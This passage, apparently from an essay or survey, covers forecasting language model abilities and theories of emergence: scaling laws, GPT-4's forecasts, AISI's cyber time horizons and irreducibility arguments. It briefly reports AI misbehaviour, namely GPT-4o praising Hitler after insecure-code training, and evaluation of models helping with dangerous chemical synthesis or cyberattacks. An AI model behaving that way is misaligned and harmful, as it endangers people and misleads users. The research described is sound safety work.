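Here *C* is the training compute, *b* is negative, and *c* is the loss that no amount of compute removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Suppose *c* is 1 and three models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, have losses of 3.00, 2.59 and 2.26. The part of the loss above 1 shrinks by about 21% each time. After four more tenfold increases in compute, the curve gives a loss of 1.50. Someone who extended a straight line through the last two losses would predict 0.94, which is below the minimum of 1.

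OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an accurate forecast of GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, using a curve relating loss to compute that it had fitted to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models with at most one thousandth of its compute. It assumed that the average of −ln(pass rate) falls as a power law in compute, the relation that PassUntil later revealed in small models. Before training finished, the company sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than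 predicted on the easiest group.

This forecast was impressive, but it covered only an ability that OpenAI could already measure. OpenAI restricted the fit to problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts. Outsiders also can't repeat the calculation, because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or training compute.

The same report includes a task on which the trend reversed. In Hindsight Neglect, a model reads about a bet and has to judge whether taking it was right, given the odds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the solved examples in the prompt are correct but misleading, because every good bet in them wins and every bad bet loses. The model then has to judge a bad bet that won or a good bet that lost. Larger models had done worse on this task than smaller ones, apparently because they were better at picking up the misleading pattern. GPT-4 did better,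 so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

### Turning a loss into a test score

A forecast of the loss is only useful for predicting abilities if someone can convert it into a test score. The usual approach is to fit a second curve to small models, such as

score = *a* exp(*cx*) + *b*

where *x* is the loss on text held out from training, and *a*, *b* and *c* are new constants. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results on 46 tasks and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, followed such a curve closely. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend at all.

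The 39% figure applies to this family of curves, not to every forecasting method. For example, Lourie and colleagues count a steep S-shaped rise as irregular, though someone with data from enough models might forecast it well. They also reused results from other researchers' models, which may share an unknown bias.

Lourie and colleagues give a more serious warning by comparing two experiments that trained models on some of the same text and tested them on some of the same tasks, but differed in details such as the model design and the number of answer options. Only one of them showed a clean trend on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. In another case, Lourie and colleagues attribute the missing trend to a range of losses that was too narrow. On one task, measuring the loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which of two training data sets seemed better.

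*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same pre-training loss have similar abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ, as long as they were trained on the same data. This makes converting loss to ability more reliable for a developer who compares models trained on one data set, but it doesn't help an outsider who compares models from different companies.

### Why multiple-choice scores are harder to predict than losses

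In 2024 Rylan Schaeffer, who had earlier called emergent abilities a possible mirage, examined why conversion so often fails on multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed each question through the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a mark:

1. The model gives the right option some probability among everything it could write.
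2. The tester discards everything except the offered options and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. The model gets a mark if the right option has the highest probability.

On a test of difficult school science, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 between compute and the log-probability of the right option. After step 2, only about 40% did, and step 3 lowered the correlations further. The wrong options cause the trouble, as this made-up question shows:

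| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 2% | 4% |
| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 1% | 6% |
| Loss on the right option | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Mark | 1 | 0 |

The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer but gets the question wrong, because one wrong option has become even more likely. These shifts don't simply cancel out over many questions. The result on a question changes only when a particular wrong option becomes more or less likely than the right one, so the average probability of wrong options is not enough to predict the score.

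Partial credit doesn't solve the problem either. The Brier score gives partial credit, but it too depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that it was about as weakly related to compute as the rescaled probabilities. They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option as well, but found that these could vary by several orders of magnitude for the same probability of the right option. Their finding applies to tests with fixed options, so it doesn't explain why an open-ended task like HumanEval might be hard to predict.

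### Placing public models on shared ability axes

Researchers who can't afford to train a series of models can use the ones that other people have released. The difficulty is that some model families get more ability from the same amount of compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, dealt with this by comparing models on ability instead of compute:

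1. They collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills.
2. They looked for directions, or axes, along which the scores rise and fall together. One axis, roughly overall ability, accounts for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three account for about 97%.
3. They fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a model's position on these axes into its score on a new task, using only the weaker models.
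4. They used the curve to predict the scores of the stronger models.

With *z* for a weighted sum of a model's positions on the three axes, plus a constant, the curve is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

If *z* rises in equal steps from −4 to 4, the score goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. A forecaster who knows the curve would expect the third score to be 50%, whereas extending the first two scores in a straight line gives 22%.

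Ruan and colleagues fitted most of their curves to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. Their predictions were accurate on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, and much more accurate than predictions from compute alone. In May 2024 they published predictions for models that did not yet exist, and that September they reported that the predictions had held up on new models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. Separately, they used weaker models to predict GPT-4's scores on two tests of multi-step tasks.

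These results are strong evidence against the view that performance on emergent tasks is inherently unpredictable. But a new model's position on the axes comes from its own scores on the standard tests, so a developer has to train and test the model first. To forecast before training, the developer would have to predict that position from compute, which Ruan and colleagues found possible within a single model family. Their curves also work best when some of the weaker models already score slightly above chance.

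The success also does not show that Wei's team should have predicted these abilities in 2022, because most of the public models that Ruan's team used came out later. The abilities could have been unpredictable from what observers had in 2022, even though they were predictable two years later.

### Fine-tuning small models to find where an ability will appear

If every available model is still guessing, there is no rise to extrapolate. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get information from such models. When they fine-tuned models on a task, the ability appeared at a higher pre-training loss, and therefore in weaker models, than it did with a few examples in the prompt. More fine-tuning data moved this threshold further towards weak models. They described scores with a line that stays flat and then bends:

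score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

The score stays at *B* until the pre-training loss *L* falls below the threshold *E*, and then rises with slope *A*. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*:

*E* = *k*(log *D*)^*α* + *C*

The researchers saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model at different points in its training, fine-tuned them on different amounts of data, and fitted both formulas together. They then extrapolated *D* down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting *E* predicts the loss at which models begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

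On four tasks, the prediction fell within 0.1 units of loss of the threshold that Snell's team later measured with models of up to 13 billion parameters. To see how early the method works, they repeated the fit with only the less trained copies. The earliest successful forecasts used copies that had received this much less compute than the first model to show the ability:

| Task | Compute ahead |
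|---|---|
| MMLU exam | 4.3 times |
| School mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| Everyday reasoning questions | 1.9 times |

The figure for school mathematics is a little generous, because a slightly later forecast on that task failed. The allowed error of 0.1 may also be less strict than it looks. Snell and colleagues applied the method to a hard programming test that the LLaMA 2 models almost entirely failed. They predicted that the ability would appear at a loss about 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model, which they estimated would require about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that scale, an error of 0.1 could mean more than a doubling in model size. Nobody has trained a LLaMA 2 model large enough to test this forecast.

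Even so, this method can forecast from models that have not visibly started to succeed, which neither OpenAI's method nor the shared axes can do. Snell's team acknowledge that their forecast reaches only fourfold, far less than the thousandfold of OpenAI's coding forecast. They also don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability already in the small model or speeds up a change that would otherwise come later. The forecast could work in either case, so its success doesn't show which is true.

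### Predicting when an ability will appear within one training run

Individual runs are harder to predict, because the random seed alone can change the timing. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when small transformers would learn to continue repeated patterns. Induction heads, which perform this task, use the output of an earlier previous-token head, so Howe treated the appearance of that earlier head as a sign that the ability would soon follow.

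In 30 runs with identical settings but different seeds, the ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, and its timing almost perfectly predicted the order in which the runs gained the ability (rank correlation 0.977). A rule based on training loss predicted this order just as well but gave only about 50 steps of warning. Forecasting step 6,525 for every run could be wrong by up to 875 steps, while Howe's forecasts used a window of only 150 steps either way.

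Howe then kept the rule fixed and tested it on new runs. The ability appeared within the predicted window in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language. Researchers work out most early-warning measures after the event, but Howe used this one to make predictions that could have failed.

Other tests showed the method's limits. Halving the size of the training steps more than doubled the wait after the alarm, so Howe replaced the fixed wait with a ratio, predicting that the ability appears at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm goes off. In another language, previous-token heads were useful for a different reason, and the alarm went off in all ten runs where Howe had made induction impossible. Adding a requirement that copying also improve slightly removed those false alarms. This is a preprint by one author about small models and an ability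 whose main components were already known, so the method can't yet be used for most abilities of a large language model.

### When the training method changes

A forecasting method can work for years and then fail because developers change how they train models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested methods that use judgements comparing pairs of models to estimate the ability of new models six months ahead. Judges calibrated on older models underestimated the mathematical ability of reasoning models released in early 2025. Reasoning models, which first appeared in late 2024, are trained to work through problems at length before answering.

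Models that used similar amounts of compute can also perform differently because of training done after pre-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites recent findings that such training often brings out latent abilities and makes these models' scores vary widely. A developer who knows the final training steps can allow for them, unlike an outsider who knows only the pre-training compute.

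More flexible forecasting methods may help. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), including the three researchers who found that only 39% of tasks followed a clean curve, trained a neural network to continue the score curves of public models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves, and it also worked on families of models it was not trained on. But a low average error can hide large errors on the few tasks where scores jump, which matter most here. If 60 tasks barely change and six jump by 20 points, a forecaster who predicts no change at all could have an average error of under 2 points.

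### Cyber ability: a trend that recent models exceeded

Since 2023, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked how well models carry out cyberattacks. It estimates models' 80% time horizons on cyber tasks, using the measure that METR applies to software. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Over a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 2.8 at the first rate and about 5.9 at the second. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

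AISI estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. At the February rate, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months. Mythos Preview, announced about six months after Sonnet 4.5, completed all six of AISI's tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. The comparison is rough because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time and there were only six tasks. AISI had timed human experts on only some of these tasks, and the longest takes 12 hours, so the tests can't measure how far Mythos Preview's ability extends.

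The February estimate did not depend on any single model, since leaving any one out kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It described the models up to then well, but it couldn't show whether later ones would follow the same curve. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction, and in May it was unsure whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

Release dates are an imperfect guide to when an ability appears. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and the later one completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

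Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the model's results on many tests as a "striking leap". According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and its security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Only Anthropic can confirm this, since outsiders can't inspect the training. If the claim is true, the skills were emergent in the sense that nobody explicitly trained the model for them.

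Finding a security flaw partly depends on reading code closely, so better coding was a good reason to expect better hacking, and AISI was already measuring the improvement in hacking. Models' ability to carry out cyberattacks was well documented before April 2026, so anyone surprised by it then had failed to anticipate it. It was more reasonable to be surprised by how much better Mythos Preview was, because the published trend pointed to slower progress.

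### Behaviours that nobody thought to list

These methods all need someone to name the ability first. Ruan's method needs scores on the new task from weaker models, Snell's needs training examples of the task, and Howe's needs a component known to form before the ability does. AISI could plot a trend in cyber ability because it had spent years writing cyber tasks.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query produces a particular bad behaviour, such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest probability they find rises predictably as they try more queries, which lets them forecast the risk for up to a thousand times as many queries. This is useful because a behaviour that occurs once in a million queries would almost certainly not appear in a test of 1,000, but would appear about 1,000 times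 in a billion. Here too, someone has to decide which behaviour to look for before estimating its probability.

People write tests for behaviours they already consider possible or important. As Barez and colleagues put it, people specify how models learn "but not what they learn". Before February 2025, someone could have forecast exactly how well GPT-4o would learn to write insecure code and still had no reason to check whether it would then praise Hitler. The record of forecasts on named benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to how well people can predict behaviour nobody has listed. People usually choose benchmarks because they expect models to improve on them, and they can often extrapolate from earlier models' scores, which don't exist for an unlisted behaviour. Three axes may capture 97% of the variation on a set of ability tests and still not help predict what a model will recommend to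 a bored user.

Knowing the mechanism behind a behaviour can help researchers predict others. Once they suspected that bad training answers strengthen a character the model already has, they could predict that training on bad advice in new subjects would also have wide effects. Without such an account, a forecaster can still predict, probably correctly, that the next large model will do something its builders did not anticipate. That is a good reason to let testers explore a model freely before release, but it doesn't help them decide where to start.

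## Limits that apply to any predictor

A reasoner far better than any human could relate hundreds of variables at once and would never forget beer it had already ordered. It would avoid most of what surprised the players, programmers and forecasters. Some surprises might remain, because foreseeing them may take an amount of computation that better reasoning cannot reduce.

### Results that only a simulation can give

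Mark Bedau built a definition of emergence on this idea in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He considers a system made of small parts, a rule that updates those parts, and the external conditions, which include the starting state and any later accidents. He calls a large-scale state of the system *weakly emergent* if it can be derived from the rule and the conditions "but only by simulation", meaning by applying the rule step by step and looking at the result. Chalmers uses the same label but requires only that the result be unexpected.

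Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which John Conway devised in 1970. Every cell on a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. The behaviour of some patterns is easy to foresee. The *glider*, for example, has five living cells and moves one cell diagonally every four steps. The *R pentomino* also has five living cells, but it spreads quickly and produces gliders. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows forever is to run it. Running it shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps, in an area of 51 by 109 cells.

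Bedau argues that the need to simulate does not come from human limitations. An ideal calculator would run the steps much faster than a person, but "she would still need to simulate". He accepts that anyone who simulates the system can in that sense predict it, though he notes that another philosopher, Stone, does not count this as prediction. In practice, a developer who tests a finished model before releasing it can foresee what the public will see, but only because the developer has already run it.

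Conway proved that some patterns in the Game of Life can work as a general-purpose computer, so no predictor that follows an algorithm, however fast, can tell for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. This limit concerns only an unlimited future. A simulation can always find the state after 1,000 steps, and every training run has a finite number of steps.

Bedau admits that for most of his examples, including the R pentomino, he knows no proof that simulation is the only way to predict their behaviour. He relies on nobody having found another way. He also admits that his definition is very broad and may even cover a knife's ability to slice bread, if that ability must be predicted from the behaviour of the knife's molecules alone. He calls weak emergence "the rule rather than the exception". By this standard, many abilities of a neural network may be emergent, including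 some that surprise nobody, so the label does not distinguish the interesting ones.

### When there is no shortcut

A process is *computationally irreducible* if there is no faster way to find its outcome than to go through its steps. The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the idea in the 1980s, and his favourite examples are *elementary cellular automata*. Each is a row of cells, each set to 0 or 1, with a rule that determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

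Two of them show the difference:

- *Rule 90.* A cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise.
- *Rule 30.* If a cell or its right neighbour is 1, the cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. Otherwise it copies its left neighbour.

Finding the value of one cell after 1,024 steps by working through every step takes about a million updates, because the cell depends on three cells one step earlier, five cells two steps earlier, and so on. Rule 90 has a shortcut. After two steps, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the two cells two places away was 1 at the start. After four steps, the same holds for the two cells four places away, and the distance doubles each time the number of steps doubles. Comparing two cells of the starting row therefore gives the value after 1,024 steps. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for rule 30, whose pattern looks random.

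Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, points out that "no shortcut" needs a careful definition. A program with a table of what every nine-cell pattern produces after four steps could jump four rows at a time, but this hardly counts as a shortcut. He therefore calls a function irreducible if every program that computes its *n*th value must first produce results close to all the earlier values. "Close" means that another program can turn such a result into the true value in about the average time of one step. The table program meets this condition because anyone can quickly fill in the three rows it skips. The shortcut for rule 90 never produces anything like the rows in between.

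Zwirn presents irreducibility as a way to define emergence without mentioning an observer, but by the end of the paper he calls his account a hybrid. The objective part is that no algorithm can skip the intermediate steps. The subjective part is the surprise, which comes from people's inability to run thousands of steps in their heads. Beings who could might find Langton's ant or the Game of Life unremarkable, but if their abilities were finite, longer or more intricate processes would still surprise them.

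Zwirn says that nobody has proved that rule 110 or Langton's ant is irreducible by his definition, or even that any irreducible function exists. The ant also shows that a process can be hard to predict at first and easy later. On a blank grid, it wanders for about 10,000 steps before it starts its highway, a pattern that repeats every 104 steps. After that, anyone can calculate its position a billion steps ahead.

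### What is proved about training

Training also applies a simple rule many times, but for some networks one can work out how a run will end without doing the run. Saxe's formula, for example, gives the time at which a simple linear network will learn a pattern.

However, no shortcut can predict the behaviour of every network with little computation. In 2020 Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved that gradient descent on a suitably built network can carry out any learning algorithm whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, provided that each weight update uses few examples. In their construction, the starting weights work rather like a program that training runs. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that some problems that a computer can solve in a given number of steps cannot be solved in far fewer. If training can carry out those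 computations too, no method can predict the outcome of every run with negligible computation.

These two theorems still allow a predictor to use far fewer steps than training does, because imitating an algorithm takes more steps than running it directly. If imitating *t* steps took *t*³ steps of training, a training run of a billion steps would imitate only 1,000 steps of the original algorithm, and a predictor who recognised the algorithm could run those 1,000 steps instead.

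The proof is also about the worst case, since Abbe and Sandon designed the starting weights for it, while developers start from random ones. Nobody has proved that ordinary training contains computations that are hard to shorten, or that it doesn't. Ordinary training might be irreducible in some respects and not in others, since OpenAI could predict GPT-4's final loss but not everything the model would do.

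A proof that a task is hard can help a forecaster. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Ran Raz about the odd-or-even task when the hidden set of bits can be any size. If a learner's memory grows more slowly than the square of the string's length, the number of random examples it needs grows exponentially with that length. Someone who knows the theorem can predict, without running such a learner, that it will fail with fewer examples.

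### Structure that a weaker observer has to learn

Finzi and colleagues propose a definition of emergence that names the observer's computing budget. It starts from the shortest way to describe some data. A description has two parts, a program that predicts the data and whatever the program fails to predict:

total length = length of program *P* + average of log₂(1/probability that *P* gives to the data)

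An observer can describe data with a program that models it, plus the extra bits needed to recover the data exactly. An observer with a fixed computing budget can use only programs that finish within that budget, and picks the one that gives the shortest total description. The length of that program is the amount of structure the observer finds in the data, which Finzi and colleagues call *epiplexity*. The number of extra bits is the amount of information that still looks random to that observer.

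The made-up numbers below show how the answer depends on the budget. The data are the later states of an automaton whose starting states the observer knows.

| Program | Program length (bits) | Unpredicted part (bits) | Total (bits) | Computing steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess every cell at random | 20 | 20,000 | 20,020 | 20,000 |
| Use a catalogue of moving patterns | 5,000 | 3,000 | 8,000 | 200,000 |
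| Simulate every step | 200 | 0 | 200 | 10,000,000 |

With 50,000 steps, an observer of the automaton can only guess, and finds 20 bits of structure. With a million, it uses the catalogue and finds 5,000 bits. With 100 million, it simulates the automaton and needs only 200 bits. The observer with a million steps has to learn the most about the automaton, because it can do better than guess but doesn't have enough steps to simulate.

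Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with chess. The rules fit in a few hundred bytes, and a short program could find perfect play by examining every possible continuation, but it would need far too much computing. A player with unlimited computing would not need to know about openings, tactics or the value of pieces, but AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, stores this knowledge in a network with tens of millions of weights.

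Their definition compares two observers, the weaker of which has a budget that becomes a vanishing fraction of the other's as the system grows. The process is emergent if both of these hold:

1. *One step.* The difference between the amounts of structure that the two observers find stays within a fixed limit, however large the system is.
2. *Many steps.* The weaker observer finds more structure than the stronger one, and the difference grows without limit as the system grows.

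In the Game of Life, both observers could predict one step with Conway's rule. To predict many steps, the stronger observer could keep applying the rule, while the weaker one would have to recognise gliders and other patterns and learn what happens when they collide. On larger grids, it would have to learn more of these patterns. This makes precise Anderson's point that knowing the fundamental laws is not enough.

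### The experiment with rule 54

Data that is hard to predict does not necessarily contain much structure that a model can learn. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of an elementary cellular automaton. The models quickly learned rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern and so left little to learn. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output was in effect random for them, and learned almost no structure from it. On rule 54 the loss fell slowly as the researchers used more computing, and the models continued to learn structure. A surprising process may therefore be one that a model can learn more about with more computing, like rule 54, or one that it learns almost nothing about, like rule 30.

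The test of emergence used rule 54 with 64 steps and compared two ways of predicting the final row. One group of models predicted it directly. The other first wrote out the row after every four steps, as a language model writes out its working, so each prediction covered four steps instead of 64.

The direct models found more structure as the computing budget grew. Below a certain budget, the step-by-step models did worse, probably because they had too little compute to work through the whole process. Above it, they became the better choice, and both the total description length and the amount of structure found dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think these models had probably learned the short, direct simulation.

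The total length dropped as the amount of structure jumped, so the step-by-step models must have become much better at the task within a small range of budgets. If the only change had been which kind of model was better, the amount of structure could have jumped while the total length stayed almost the same, just as a winner-takes-all score can jump after a small change.

The experiment does not prove that rule 54 meets the definition, which concerns what happens as rows become longer without limit. The rows in the experiment had 64 cells. Finzi and colleagues also estimate the amount of structure from trained networks, because nobody can search through all possible programs. They have not proved that the Game of Life meets their definition either, and they offer rule 54 only as evidence that some process does. Even their proof that data can contain unlimited structure depends on the unproved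 assumption, common in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The proof shows only that structure grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length, and the logarithm grows very slowly.

They regard the drop above the threshold as unusual. They expect more computing to reveal more structure in text or pictures. A short program might in principle generate such data by simulating the physics of the world, but no real observer would have enough computing power to run it.

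In this experiment the network is the observer and the automaton is the process. To apply the definition to surprising networks, we would have to treat training as the process and the forecaster as the observer. Each update of the weights follows a known rule, but a forecaster who lacks the compute for the whole run has to learn other things, such as how loss falls with scale, when induction heads form, or how characters from the training text affect a chatbot. The comparison fits well, but nobody has shown that training meets the definition.

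### Coarse behaviour can remain predictable

The main reply to arguments from irreducibility is that people seldom need to know every detail. In 2004 Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld replaced blocks of cells in elementary automata with single cells and looked for a simpler rule that the blocks followed. They found such rules for automata in all of Wolfram's classes, from the simplest to the most complicated. At least one of these automata can carry out any computation, so its exact behaviour is as hard to predict as anything a computer does.

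Rule 146 shows how this is possible. A 0 with exactly one neighbour equal to 1 becomes 1, and a 1 stays 1 only if both its neighbours are 1. From a random start, the pattern looks disorderly. But trying the possible combinations shows that three 1s in a row can appear only beneath five 1s in a row. A solid stretch of 1s therefore loses two cells at every step, and no new stretch of three or more ever forms. A stretch of 101 cells will shrink to three after 49 steps, whatever the surrounding cells are.

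A description can also be too coarse to be useful. Replacing every block with 0, for example, makes the result perfectly predictable but leaves no information. The reply therefore works only when the coarse quantity is what people want to know.

Finzi and colleagues trained a language model that could not predict the exact state of a chaotic system but still learned a useful coarse description of it. The system was the Lorenz equations, in which small differences between starting states grow exponentially. The model had to predict the state after enough time for a difference to grow by a factor of about ten trillion. Given the starting state to only ten bits of precision, it did no better than a model that never saw the starting state. But it did learn the butterfly-shaped region where the system spends its time, and roughly how often the system visits each part.

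A predictor can lack information that no amount of computing would recover. For example, a predictor who did not know a neural network's exact starting weights and the rounding during its training could not foresee its final weights, but, if the network was an image classifier, could still foresee its accuracy.

Coarse predictions can come from observed cases rather than theory. Bedau notes that one can run many random starting patterns in the Game of Life, count how many soon produce a glider (most do), and use the result to predict the proportion among new patterns. The only known way to tell whether a typical single pattern will produce one is still to run it. By his definition, then, a weakly emergent property can be easy to forecast if somebody has already observed enough similar cases. OpenAI likewise forecast GPT-4's loss from observed cases rather than from the update rule.

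### Whether "real" and "relative to an observer" conflict

*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports Wilson's 2013 objection that Bedau's definition of weak emergence describes knowledge rather than the world, because it depends on what can be derived. Bedau had already argued in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (2008) that weak emergence involves a distinctive kind of complex pattern in the causes themselves, whether or not anyone studies them.

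I think Bedau is right that his criterion does not depend on anyone's ignorance. Whether a derivation without simulation exists is a mathematical fact, like the irrationality of the square root of 2. A newly discovered shortcut would show that people had been wrong to call something weakly emergent. Wilson's objection does have some force against the stronger claim that weak emergence adds anything to the world beyond the parts and what they do. Bedau does not need that claim, and in 1997 he defended weak emergence partly because it avoids making the claim.

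The definition of Finzi and colleagues depends on the observer only through the observer's computing budget. For a given budget, the amount of structure the observer must learn is a matter of fact and does not depend on how surprised they feel.

Abrahão and Zenil (2021), in *Emergence and Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Systems and Observers*, treat emergence as relative to the observer's formal theory, a view close to Hempel and Oppenheim's. But Abrahão and Zenil also prove that in some systems new information builds up so fast that every observer, whatever their theory, eventually finds the behaviour emergent. The result covers only systems that a computer could simulate exactly, and it does not give a single time by which every theory will have failed.

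Under each of these definitions, emergence can be both real and relative to an observer. The two conflict only if "relative" means that emergence depends on what somebody happens to feel or know. Anyone who calls a behaviour unforeseeable should therefore specify the predictor's computing budget, information and theory, and the level of detail they want to predict. For example, the exact final weights may be unforeseeable for every predictor that cannot run the training, even if one with the same budget could foresee whether the network will learn to add.

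## Tests that separate emergence from a failure to anticipate

A claim that people failed to foresee a behaviour becomes precise when it names the predictor. A claim of emergence must instead identify something about the network, and two recent accounts disagree about what. Krakauer and colleagues ask for evidence from inside the network, which few studies have supplied. Every trained network already meets Havlík's requirement.

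### Two standards for an emergence claim

Krakauer and colleagues treat coarse-graining as the minimum, and use the word "emergence" when at least some of five conditions hold:

1. *Scaling.* Adding more of the same components produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
2. *Criticality.* The organisation changes rapidly as a control variable, such as temperature, passes a critical value, and the new organisation has a new description.
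3. *Compression.* The system forms a compressed internal model of its data and uses it to work better.
4. *Novel bases.* The system finds a small alphabet of patterns from which it can rebuild a large amount of data.
5. *Generalisation.* What the system learned on one task lets it solve different ones.

Krakauer and colleagues count a jump in performance as emergence only if the system's organisation changes with it. Surprise is not one of their criteria. A program that needs one last control loop to work improves abruptly when someone adds the loop, but they do not call that emergence. They also reject *double descent*, in which a network's error on new data falls as the network grows, rises, and then falls again, because ordinary regression can show the same pattern. They are more persuaded by Guth and Ménard, who found that the statistical pattern of the weights changed from one type to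 another at the peak of the error, which suggests that the network had reorganised.

Their distinction between *knowledge-out* and *knowledge-in* systems explains why they don't accept behaviour alone as evidence of emergence. In a knowledge-out system, many simple and nearly identical parts follow simple rules, and complex structure results. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage under pressure because of how its atoms interact. Knowledge-in systems, such as brains, economies and language models, absorb structure from a complicated environment, and learning adjusts each part individually. Their complicated behaviour may therefore just reflect complicated data.

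A network could add two three-digit numbers by storing all 810,000 answers, or by storing the 200 results of adding two digits with or without a carried 1 and applying them column by column. Either method would get every answer right. Only a network that uses the column method can be described by a few variables, the digits and the carry, in place of its weights. A researcher has to look inside the network or test it on longer numbers to tell which method it uses.

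This standard is weakest in its treatment of design. Krakauer and colleagues note that people rarely call engineered systems emergent, because those systems do what their designers intended. They would hardly use the word for a behaviour that extensive training has "programmed". Yet they count flocking, which they attribute to evolution, as knowledge-in emergence, and it is hard to see why evolution can shape an emergent behaviour but training can't.

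The network that adds modulo 113 shows the difficulty. It was trained directly to produce correct sums, and it has some of the clearest coarse-grained variables anyone has found in a network. Excluding it would make emergence depend on what the trainers wanted, but a test that includes it would also include a pocket calculator, which also works with digits and carries rather than single voltages. Krakauer and colleagues could accept that a calculator shows emergence, but emergence would then be common and have little to do with surprise.

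When a network learns to recognise cats, including ones it has never seen, the ability is spread across its weights, and no single unit or layer has it. Havlík therefore calls this ability an emergent property of the whole network. An engineer can follow a conventional program rule by rule, but in practice nobody can infer what a large network will do from its single units. For this reason, he thinks debates about metrics, loss thresholds and in-context learning miss what kind of thing these abilities are.

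This criterion also fits networks with no abilities. If someone shuffles the cat recogniser's weights at random, the new network is just as nonlinear and its output is no easier to deduce from single units, but it can't recognise anything. The inability to deduce the whole from single units therefore doesn't distinguish the two networks. Havlík could reply that only abilities count as emergent, but then every ability of every trained network qualifies, which is also the drawback of CSET's usage.

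If a network stored all 810,000 sums across many units, Havlík would have reason to call its ability emergent, but Krakauer and colleagues would not.

### Checking the scores, the models and the runs

The easiest test is to score the same answers with a second metric. If the rise becomes smooth, the scoring rule produced the jump, though the network may still have acquired a new method. If the jump remains under a continuous metric, the model's probabilities themselves jumped. The second metric has to measure the ability in question, as the Brier score showed.

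The gaps in size between models limit how sudden a rise in scores anyone can claim. GPT-3 has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so a steady climb in addition scores and a leap at 100 billion would produce the same two points on the graph. Adding three models, with about 25, 48 and 91 billion parameters, would narrow the location of any leap to a 1.9-fold range of sizes. Adding test questions would instead help check whether the smaller models truly score zero.

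Retraining a model with new random seeds shows whether it is typical of its size. If 30% of runs learn an ability, nine runs give a 96% chance of seeing at least one success. One run is a fair sample if the results form a single cluster, but if they form two, the claim should be about how often runs of that size succeed.

Testers should also try hard to elicit the ability in earlier models. If they succeed, and the procedure did not create the ability, then the earlier models already had it before anyone was surprised by it. Testers who have spent weeks on prompts for the new model should spend as long on the old one before they conclude that it lacks the ability.

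### Forecasts, including those of things that never happened

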